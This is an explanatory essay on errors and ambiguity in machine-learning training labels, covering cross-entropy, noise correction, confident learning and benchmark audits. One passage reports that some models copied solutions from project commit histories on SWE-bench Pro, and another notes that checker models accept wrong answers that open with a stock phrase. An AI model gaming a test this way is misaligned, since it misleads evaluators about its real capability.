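# Correctable errors and inherent ambiguity in training labels

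## What a training label is and what "ground truth" assumes

In machine learning, a label is the answer that a dataset records for an example. For instance, a person looks at a photograph and types "cat". The dataset holds thousands of such pairs, and a training program adjusts a model until it responds to a photograph with the recorded word or something close to it. This is called supervised learning. Labels can fail in two ways, which call for different treatment but can look identical in a spreadsheet of annotators' answers. Some labels are false, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat, and can be corrected using other evidence. Others answer questions, including many moral dilemmas, for which no further evidence would establish one answer as correct, and it is hard to say what correcting such a label would mean.

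An item is one thing that needs a label, such as an image, a pair of sentences or a moral scenario. An annotator is a person who assigns a label to an item, usually called a rater when the label is a score or a preference between two answers from a model. Careful projects ask several annotators to label each item and then reduce their labels to one, usually by majority vote. This step is called aggregation. The resulting label is the ground truth, meaning the label that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call items "objects" and aggregation "reduction".

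Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) point out in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that in the standard image datasets, the "true" category of a picture is whatever most people chose or whatever the dataset's creators decided. This usually does no harm, but it can produce odd results. Kucharski gives an example in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* from GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions. Five people read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One tagged it with excitement and joy, another with approval and relief, a third with admiration, a fourth with gratitude, and the fifth with approval and desire. The dataset kept any emotion that at least two annotators had picked, so the ground truth for this comment is "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

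The dataset's builders trained a language model on these consensus labels, and it reached an F1 score of 0.46. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or adds a wrong one. Kucharski then scored each human annotator against the consensus in the same way and found that the model beat 87% of them. As Kucharski argues, the model had at best learned the output of the aggregation rule, which individual annotators had never been trying to predict. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it understood emotions better than people do.

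What the phrase "ground truth" takes for granted shows up clearly in an equation that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt from survey research and psychological testing:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$, $\mu_j$ is the item's true label, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the error. (The plus sign is schematic for labels like "cat", which aren't numbers; Chew and colleagues do the sum on a hidden numerical scale and convert the result into a probability of labelling correctly.) The error comes from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's standing habits and gaps in knowledge, and passing lapses such as tiredness. $\mu$ has no subscript $i$ because the truth is assumed to depend only on the item, not on who judges it. Two annotators who give incompatible labels therefore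 cannot both be right, and all of their disagreement counts as error. Chew and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for tasks such as recognising digits but doubtful for tasks such as judging whether a remark is toxic.

### How a model learns from labels

Training needs a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. For classification the common choice is cross-entropy, which for $N$ items and $C$ possible answers is

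$$CE = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_{j,c}\,\log \hat{y}_{j,c}$$

where $y_{j,c}$ is the target probability of answer $c$ for item $j$ and $\hat{y}_{j,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Training adjusts the model to make this number small. With a single label per item, the target is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for every other, and the inner sum shrinks to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded answer. If the label is "cat" and the model gave "cat" 90%, the loss on that photograph is about 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. In words, cross-entropy rewards a model for putting probability on the recorded answer, and it penalises confidence in some other answer very heavily.

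The targets need not be all-or-nothing. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) applies the same formula with $y$ set to the proportions in which the annotators chose each answer. A target of this kind is a soft label. The reason it works is worth deriving, because much that happens to models trained on conflicting labels follows from it. Suppose a model meets many photographs that it cannot tell apart, and a fraction $q$ of them carry the label "cat" while the rest carry "dog". If the model gives "cat" probability $p$, its average loss is

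$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is zero where $q/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, which holds only at $p=q$. If 90% of the labels are "cat", a model that gives "cat" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.33. A model that gives it 99% has a higher average loss, 0.47, because its loss on each "dog" label is much larger. With any number of possible answers, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true distribution of the labels. *TokenPB* (2026) sets out the classical proof, which rests on Gibbs' inequality.

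Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Such rules, in the words of *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), "promote honest reporting of uncertainties". But the honesty is towards the labels. Nothing in the formula refers to the animal in the photograph. If nine annotators in ten had typed "dog" under a cat, the loss would be lowest for a model that gave "dog" 90%, and if six in ten had approved of some course of action, it would be lowest at 60% approval. The arithmetic is the same whether the minority is mistaken or merely of another opinion. (This is the ideal case. A real network uses the same internal weights for every item, so it cannot always fit each label separately, and what it picks up from one item affects its answers on others.)

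Developers have mostly trained on one label per item. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, attributes this more to habit than to any technical obstacle, because annotation platforms developed around single-label output, most training pipelines inherited the convention, and replacing the single label with the spread of annotators' answers takes a change of one line of code. Peterson and colleagues state that training on the most popular label is optimal only if, for any given image, every other label has a probability of zero. When people disagree, the majority label sets a target of 100% for an answer that perhaps 60% of them gave.

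A chatbot is trained in several stages, each with its own kind of label. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge from a very large amount of data, and post-training, which refines the model. In pre-training on text, the label at each point is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so whoever wrote the text has unknowingly acted as an annotator. In fine-tuning on labelled answers, the label is a complete reply to an instruction, usually written by a person, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the cross-entropy loss covers only the words of the reply. In training on human preferences, the label is a rater's choice of one answer over another. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers, and its scores then guide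 the chatbot's training.

### Three cases

An annotator might label a photograph of a cat "dog" because the picture is small and dark, or because they click the wrong button. The label is false, and someone could find that out by looking again, asking more people, or finding a sharper picture of the same animal.

A web page that names Sydney, rather than Canberra, as the capital of Australia supplies another sort of false label. Nobody annotated the page, but in pretraining "Sydney" is the target that follows "the capital of Australia is". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a training corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", and the aim of pretraining is to approximate the distribution of the text, errors included. Unlike a slip of the mouse, the Sydney mistake is one that many people make for the same reason, since Sydney is the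 bigger and more famous city.

The last case comes from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Should the bystander divert it? An annotator's yes or no can go into a dataset like any other label. But the scenario already stipulates how many people are on each track and what will happen to them, so a sharper picture or an atlas would not help. Two annotators can agree on every fact about the trolley and still give opposite labels, and no further evidence about the trolley would establish that one of them was wrong. The case does not rule out the view, held by some philosophers, that moral questions have true answers.

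### Disagreement and settling facts

Two questions about an item are easy to confuse: whether its annotators disagree, and whether there is a fact that settles it, meaning one that would establish a single answer as correct if it were known. Counting the labels can answer only the first question.

The fact that determines the correct label may lie outside the item and be unavailable to the annotators. Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 pictures, about 51 for each. They chose a collection of tiny images, 32 pixels on a side, partly because the low resolution makes people's answers vary. When annotators split between "cat" and "dog" on one of these images, the split is a good record of how uncertain people are, but the animal still belongs to a single species, which a better photograph would have shown.

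Agreement among annotators is therefore not enough by itself to justify assuming a single ground truth; there must also be a reason why one answer would be correct. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, writes that the assumption makes sense when annotators "highly agree", and gives examples such as whether an image contains a bird and what the capital of Italy is. In each example, a fact determines the answer whether or not people agree about it. If annotators all believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, their agreement would be just as high, but the label would be false. Plank does separate annotation errors, such as slips of attention, from variation in which several answers are plausible, so her position is more careful than the agreement criterion alone.

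Crossing the two questions, and dividing agreement on settled items into right and wrong, gives five cases.

| Do the annotators agree? | Does a fact settle the item? | Example | What a majority vote returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, on the right answer | Yes | Everyone labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat" | The truth |
| Yes, on a wrong answer | Yes | Everyone names Sydney as the capital of Australia | The shared misconception |
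| No | Yes | Ten people work out 48 × 17 in their heads and give several answers (it is 816) | The truth, if enough of them calculate correctly |
| No | No | A mixed panel divides over diverting the trolley | The view of the larger camp |
| Yes | No | A panel recruited from people with one moral outlook all say "divert" | The view of that group |

Aggregation works best for the hard sum, because independent mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers and the correct answer gets the most votes. Kucharski recalls the classic demonstration, which Francis Galton published in 1907. Hundreds of people at a livestock competition guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. The guesses varied widely, but the ox could be weighed on a set of scales. Kucharski contrasts this with emotion labels, which can't be checked against any such measurement,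 and quotes the columnist Marilyn vos Savant's remark that "math answers aren't determined by votes".

Annotators can also disagree persistently about settled matters outside arithmetic. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, two annotators check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One, who has medical knowledge, marks it true on two occasions, and the other marks it false both times. Asking them again would not resolve the disagreement, but the claim is still true. For real medical data, Basile and colleagues report a kappa of 0.29 for agreement between raters who look for ischemia (a shortage of blood supply) in recordings of brain activity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Presumably each patient either had ischemia or did not, so a low kappa on such a task is a reason to look for better tests or better-trained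 raters rather than to call the diagnosis a matter of opinion.

The shared misconception is a harder problem in practice because the labels show no sign of it. Basile and colleagues warn that majority voting fails when an item is so complex that most raters misjudge it and the experts are a minority. If experts are rare enough, a small panel may include none, and the dataset then records unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

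When nothing settles which label is correct, how much annotators agree depends on who is on the panel as well as on what they are looking at. Sirotkina collected about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images from 5,575 adults in the United States, and argues from them that the same photograph can look divisive when annotators are grouped by one social characteristic and largely consensual when they are grouped by another. If a developer had recruited from only one of the groups that disagreed, the image would have received a near-unanimous label that looked like a fact about the picture. Sirotkina's general point is that a single label favours whoever is most represented among the annotators. A panel judging trolley problems would also agree if all its members believed in minimising deaths, and adding more people with that belief would only make the result look firmer.

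So an item can be ambiguous even when annotators agree, as the like-minded panel shows, and annotators can disagree about an item that has one right answer, as they do on the hard sum. Disagreement is still useful evidence of ambiguity. Sirotkina observes that factual questions about images, such as whether a crowd is present, tend to produce substantially higher agreement than evaluative questions, so a badly split item deserves a second look. The reviewer then has to work out what would settle the item, which can't be determined from the labels.

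## Structured errors and how other context corrects them

A label is an error when it contradicts a fact that doesn't depend on what annotators wrote. For example, "dog" is an error for a photograph of a cat, even if every annotator chose it.

The evidence that can expose a labelling error depends on what the error itself depends on. A random error does not depend on the item's content. If an annotator's finger slips, a cat is equally likely to be labelled a dog, a lorry or a frog. Other errors depend on the item's true class. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) observe that a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". If errors depended only on class, every leopard would be equally likely to be mislabelled, whether its photograph was sharp or blurred. Often the risk also varies within a class, because something about the particular item misleads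 people. In *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) give an example from part-of-speech tagging of tweets, where two annotators confused the noun "advice" with the verb "advise".

Label errors are structured when they depend on the class, the item or the annotator, such as one who calls every big cat a tiger. Someone who knew the pattern could predict where the wrong labels would fall. Chong and colleagues point out that real label errors are almost always related to the text, whereas experimenters usually simulate them by flipping labels at random. The difference matters for several results below because random errors are the easiest to overcome.

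### Undoing a known pattern of error

Suppose annotators label 1,000 photographs by whether they contain a cat, and 900 of them do. They miss the cat in 30% of those 900 and report one in 10% of the other 100. A noise transition matrix lists such rates, here with one row for each true answer and one column for each recorded answer.

| True answer | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|
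| Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The dataset will hold 630 correct yeses and 10 false ones, so the recorded share of "yes" is 0.64, although the true share is 0.90. A model that could not tell the photographs apart would minimize its cross-entropy loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.64.

Anyone who knows the matrix can run the calculation backwards. Let $\theta$ be the true share of "yes", $\alpha$ the rate at which annotators turn "no" into "yes", and $\beta$ the rate at which they turn "yes" into "no". The recorded share $r$ is

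$$r = (1-\beta)\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With the numbers above, this is $(0.64-0.10)/(0.70-0.10) = 0.54/0.60 = 0.90$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for cases where a language model grades answers and makes both false-positive and false-negative errors. Statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper.

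The correction restores the proportion but does not repair any individual label. Of the 360 photographs recorded as "no", 270 contain a cat, and the formula cannot identify which ones. A developer can still use it to judge how far to trust each kind of label. In this dataset, a "no" is wrong 75% of the time, while a "yes" is right 98% of the time.

The two error rates can't be worked out from the recorded labels alone, because a recorded share of 0.64 would also arise if the annotators made no mistakes and 640 of the photographs contained cats. The rates usually come from a calibration set, a sample of items whose true labels somebody has established separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the corrected figure is unbiased if the rates are exactly right, but a calibration set yields only estimates of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*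 (2026), a study of peer review, used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

They assume that the rates are the same across all 65,704 and list this as a limitation. The assumption would fail for the cat photographs if the calibration set contained mostly sharp pictures and the full dataset mostly blurred ones, in which annotators miss half the cats instead of 30%. The recorded share would then be 0.46, and the formula, still using the old matrix, would return 0.60 instead of 0.90. The correction therefore fails when errors depend on the item, unless someone notices that blur matters and measures the rates for blurred pictures separately.

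The denominator, $1-\alpha-\beta$, measures how strongly the labels depend on the truth. If annotators missed half the cats and reported cats in 40% of the photographs without one, the denominator would be 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the recorded share would move the corrected share by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. When the denominator is zero, annotators are as likely to write "yes" for a photograph without a cat as for one with a cat, so no formula can recover any information about the true share from their labels.

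Developers can also apply the correction during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, consider models trained with an automatic checker that gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects. They replace each reward $R$ with $(R-\alpha)/(1-\alpha-\beta)$. With the rates from the cat example, the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers ($\alpha = 0.1$) and rejects 30% of correct ones ($\beta = 0.3$), so an accepted answer counts as 1.5 and a rejected one as about −0.17. The rewards then average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the same as a perfect checker would give. In experiments on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues report results close to those of training on error-free rewards.

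The proof by Cai and colleagues assumes that the checker's error rates are known and do not vary with the content of the answer. They acknowledge that real checkers' error rates do vary with content. They cite findings that language models used as checkers wrongly accept between 35% and 66.8% of incorrect answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. In such cases they treat their rates as averages. They found that the method still helped under this less regular noise, though the formula no longer removes all the bias.

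### Similar items with correct labels

Often nobody has measured the error rates, but a model can still correct errors using the rest of the training data. For example, a handwritten 7 mislabelled "3" may be one of thousands of 7s. If their most common label is "7", a model that treats them alike will give "7" as its most likely answer for the mislabelled one too.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on the version with the most random labels still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, which has far more categories, the correct category was among the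 network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time with five random labels for each correct one.

Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST figure. With ten digits, about ten of the 100 random labels will be right by chance. Of every 101 labels on images of a 7, about 11 are therefore "7" and about 10 are each of the other digits. The probabilities with the lowest loss are then about 10.9% for "7" and 9.9% for each other digit. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would assign a low probability to every digit, but its top answer would always be right. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved a general version: if wrong labels are spread evenly across the other categories, suitable networks approach the best achievable accuracy, given unlimited data, as long as the share of wrong labels is below $(K-1)/K$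 for $K$ categories. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels were wrong in the most diluted MNIST data.

When the correct label leads the next most common one by only one label in a hundred, detecting that lead takes a large dataset. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when each image also had ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each had fifty.

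Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured errors. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they made one wrong digit progressively more common, until it was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the wrong label was almost as common as the right one. They conclude that networks cope with structured noise as long as the right label is even slightly more common than every wrong one. The experiment covers only class-dependent errors, where the wrong label depends on the digit but not on how a particular image looks. Badly written 7s that everyone reads as 1s would be a different case, because the correct label could be the most common one for 7s in general and still be rare for those that look like 1s.

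(Most of these experiments reused the same images, with the correct label once and random labels the other times, so a sceptic might say that the network only had to count labels on each picture. Rolnick and colleagues checked this by putting the random labels on fresh images instead, and the results were essentially identical.)

A model can also help find wrong labels. Confident learning, the method of Northcutt and colleagues, divides the dataset into parts and trains models so that each item's predicted probabilities come from a model that was not trained on its label. It then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average predicted probability of that category among the items labelled with it. An item labelled "cheetah" counts as a probable lynx if its probability for "lynx" reaches the lynx threshold. If several categories reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable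 one. Counting these cases gives an estimate of how often each true category receives each label, and hence of the transition matrix, without a calibration set.

The thresholds account for a model being more confident about some categories than others. If its average probability is 95% for cheetahs and 55% for lynxes, a 60% probability of "lynx" on a picture labelled "cheetah" is good reason to suspect the label, but a 60% probability of "cheetah" on a picture labelled "lynx" is not, because it is well below the cheetah average.

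This method produced the best-known estimate of how many labels in standard datasets are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used test sets. For each flagged item they checked, five online workers said whether they saw the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither, and the original label stood if at least three of the five supported it. On average, 51% of the flags were confirmed as errors, and from these the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels across the ten sets were wrong. The rate ran from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

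The workers reviewed 5,440 flagged ImageNet images, upholding the original label on 2,524 and rejecting it on 2,916. For 1,428 of the rejected labels, a majority agreed on the model's suggestion, and the researchers called these correctable. A majority saw both the labelled object and the suggested one in 597 images and neither in 293, and no answer won a majority for the other 598. The workers' votes therefore supplied a clear replacement for only about half of the rejected labels. The proportion was lower still for IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", where the workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 rejected labels.

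Confident learning is therefore better for choosing which labels to re-examine than for correcting them automatically. It assumes that every item has one true label, but some of its flags result from faults in the list of categories. The original method estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles were mislabelled as "projectile", although a missile is a projectile. For CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flags, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise found that flagged errors on that dataset did not match the ones people recognise. Chong and colleagues got good results on text with a simpler procedure, in which people re-check the items with the highest loss, those whose recorded labels the model assigns the lowest probability. They also found that real errors are harder to detect by this measure than randomly flipped labels.

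### Other annotators and other players

A second annotator helps if they don't make the same mistake on the same item. Suppose each annotator recognises a cat 70% of the time and their lapses are independent. A majority of five will then be right on 84% of the cats, and a majority of 25 on 98%. If all the lapses have the same cause, such as a cat hidden behind a curtain, 25 annotators are no better than one. (The Dawid-Skene model refines the vote by estimating a separate transition matrix for each annotator.)

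This kind of vote can happen inside a model, without anyone collecting several labels for one item. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in records of human chess games. They used about a billion games from the website Lichess, but trained each model only on games between players below a maximum rating. They didn't give the models the rules or any indication of which moves were good. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at around 1500.

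They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as its probability indicates, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Lowering the temperature is one form of sharpening, which means any step that moves a model's probability towards the answer that is already most likely. If four players in ten find the best move in a position and the other six each make a different blunder, a model trained on their games will give the best move 40% and each blunder 10%. At temperature 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, which is no better than the group. Near temperature 0 it plays the best move almost every time, without any training on games by better players.

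Zhang and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting where every player faces the same positions, that a model that reproduces the average of its sources can't do better than the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. They also prove that a model that picks the most probable move can. In the chess experiments, lowering the temperature led the model to choose the top move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, in 29.6% of positions, up from 22.6%. The gain in winning chances averaged only about two percentage points per move but was much larger in a few positions, which fits the idea that favouring the most probable move removes occasional blunders.

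The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' mistakes are less varied, and they found less variety in this group's moves. On this account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 mostly lack the same knowledge of chess, so a vote among them can't supply it.

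### Other passages that state the same fact

Many web pages state the same facts, so they can serve as votes on those facts, much as labels from a panel of annotators do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the chess work to this case in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people and places so that a language model could not already know the answers, then generated text from simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about it. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's 20% at temperature 1.

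The correct answer won with about 20 votes in 100 because the 80 wrong ones were scattered. Each expert's false beliefs were drawn independently at random, so "the capital of X" might have dozens of wrong answers with a vote or two each. Real mistakes cluster on the same wrong answers. If 40 of 100 web pages name Canberra as the capital of Australia, Canberra wins when the other 60 are split among Sydney, Melbourne and Perth with fewer than 40 each, but loses when all 60 name Sydney.

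Abreu and colleagues recognise that non-experts often share misconceptions, and they tested whether people's tendency to write more about what they know could make up for this. They gave each simulated expert areas of strength and varied how closely the expert kept to them. With enough experts who mostly stuck to their own subjects, the model became highly accurate even though each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. They derive the condition that people who are more likely to write about a question must also be more likely to get it right. That seems plausible for constitutional law or organic chemistry, but much less so for popular health advice.

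A model's answer to a question may depend on passages about other things as well as on how often each answer appears in the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a faulty one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. At 86 million parameters, the largest size in the main experiment, the correct solution received 59.0% when the errors were random. The models presumably learned something from the other problems, all of which obeyed the same arithmetic, but Krestnikov's two attempts to identify the mechanism failed. Smaller models did not show this advantage, and in the main experiments no model of any size showed it when all the faulty solutions followed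 one consistent false rule.

Krestnikov also shows why a common test overstates how well such models distinguish correct solutions from faulty ones. The test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one faulty solution. If errors can take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies might give the correct solution 50% and each faulty form 5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the errors together are just as probable. The 86-million-parameter models scored 87.4% on a test of this type. For someone who only needs the right answer from the model, it is good enough that the right answer wins because the errors are split among many forms.

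### An independent check

All the corrections so far rely on more labels of the same general kind. An independent check uses evidence that doesn't come from the source of the mistake, such as a calculator for a multiplication, a DNA test for an animal in a blurred photo, or an atlas for a capital city. One reliable check can correct a mistake however many labels repeat it, so it is the only remedy when most of the labels are wrong in the same way and nobody knows the error rates.

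Recent audits of benchmarks (sets of tasks that developers use to compare models) have used such checks. They examined test labels, which determine whether a model's answer scores a point. A wrong test label distorts the score without teaching the model anything. But the errors arise in much the same way as in training data, and the audits record in unusual detail what it took to find them.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new edition on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135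 of the faulty problems, more than nine in ten, and removed the other 12. Expert vetting had not prevented the errors, but because each problem was a mathematical question, people could work out its answer again.

An earlier correction shows that the fault can lie outside the label. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, errors involving two of the hardest problems were found in January 2026 to have affected scores. In one, the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI re-graded the models' existing answers. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch AI had to run the leading models again because their old answers were to a different question.

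Most of the errors found in audits of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, are faulty questions. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left open, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that it didn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

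These errors are structured because nearly all of them record a correct solution as a failure, and anyone who compares the tests with the description can predict which solutions will be affected. The 59.4% applies only to tasks selected because a model struggled with them, and it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not look for flaws in the 362 tasks outside that selection.

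OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these were reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code investigated each task, and a researcher judged their reports and counted 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers per task, working in parallel, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. The definitions differ, since OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too lax, but the range of estimates suggests that careful reviewers still disagree about what makes a task broken.

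The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete solutions could explain some of those points, and so could prior knowledge of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

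OpenAI gave its agents the surrounding code because a vague description is often clear to someone who knows the project, and the same reasoning applies well beyond programming. If a request doesn't mention the output format, reading more of the code may show that every similar function returns a list, so this one should too. In other tasks, nothing in the project indicates what the hidden tests require, and somebody would have to add the missing fact to the description before a failed test could count as a wrong answer.

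### When a structured error is correctable

A label error can be corrected only if some fact makes the label false and some obtainable evidence depends on that fact. How much more is needed depends on whether anyone knows the pattern of the error.

If nobody does, the correct label has to be more common than any single wrong one among the items, annotators or passages that the model treats alike. It doesn't need a majority, but there must be enough data for its lead to show. The mistakes must also have different causes, because copies of one mistake raise the wrong label's count without adding evidence.

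If the error rates are known, the errors can be corrected for even when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose the annotators of the 1,000 photographs had misread their instructions and recorded "no" for 80% of the cats and "yes" for 70% of the photographs without one. Nearly four in five labels would be false, and the recorded share of "yes" would be 0.25. The formula gives $(0.25-0.70)/(0.20-0.70)$, which is again 0.90. A majority vote or a model trained on the raw labels would get most of the photographs wrong. Someone with the matrix could recover the true share exactly and correct most of the labels by reversing them all.

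That knowledge has to come from something other than the suspect labels, such as a calibration set, a re-worked proof or a reading of the code, and it has to cover the kinds of items on which the errors occur.

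## When a model learns the error instead of correcting it

Someone who knows the pattern behind a set of wrong labels can use it to correct them. Ordinary training tends to make a model reproduce the errors instead. It adjusts the model to predict the labels in the dataset, and when the wrong labels follow a pattern, learning that pattern lowers the loss.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cats, of which 100 are night shots. The annotators label all the daytime pictures correctly but label 90 of the night ones "dog". A model that can't tell night from day gets its lowest average loss, 0.30, by giving "cat" a probability of 91% on every picture. A model that can tell them apart can give "cat" close to 100% by day and 10% by night, which reduces the loss to 0.03. A model that recognised every cat and gave "cat" 99% throughout would have a loss of 0.42, so training would push it toward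 the wrong label on the night pictures.

If the 90 wrong labels had fallen on the 1,000 photographs at random, no feature of a picture would predict them, and a model could not achieve a loss below 0.30 on new photographs with the same rate of error. A large network can memorise random errors in its training data, but that doesn't help it predict errors in new photographs. Here the errors do depend on what is in the picture, so the same ability to tell pictures apart that helps a model recognise cats also helps it predict which cats the annotators will mislabel.

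### Human errors and random errors

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared realistic and random errors on TweetNLP, a set of 1,827 American tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had later labelled the same 26,435 words and symbols, and their majority vote differed from the experts' label on about 20% of them, which gave the researchers a set of real human errors.

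The researchers put errors into the dataset in five ways. Two were artificial and swapped labels either at random or at fixed rates between one category and another. The other three drew on the crowd's labels. One replaced randomly chosen labels with the label of a worker who disagreed. Another added all of one worker's disagreeing labels, then all of a second worker's, and so on, as if a project had trained some of its staff badly. The last used the crowd's majority label where it differed from the experts'. For each method, the researchers made versions of the dataset with eight levels of error from 0 to 20% and fine-tuned a language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on each. They tested each fine-tuned model once against the experts' labels and once against labels with the same kind of errors as its training data.

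With the artificial errors, accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high even at the higher error rates. With the crowd-majority errors, it fell roughly in line with the share of wrong labels, while the score on the faulty test labels appeared to rise. Chong and colleagues conclude that models learn patterns of human error from training data in which as few as 5–15% of the labels are wrong.

When the training data contained all the crowd's majority errors, the model scored 82.0% on the experts' labels, only slightly better than the 79.5% or so that a perfect copy of the crowd would have scored. A model trained on a version with 5% errors, mostly from individual workers, scored 92.8%. Yet both models scored 89.3% on their own faulty test sets, so a developer whose test labels came from the same source as the training labels would have thought them equally good.

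Re-checking the suspicious labels helped little here. When Chong and colleagues corrected the test labels with the highest loss, the inflated 89.3% fell only to 88.5%. After training on the crowd's mistakes, the model gave many of them a high probability, so they no longer looked suspicious.

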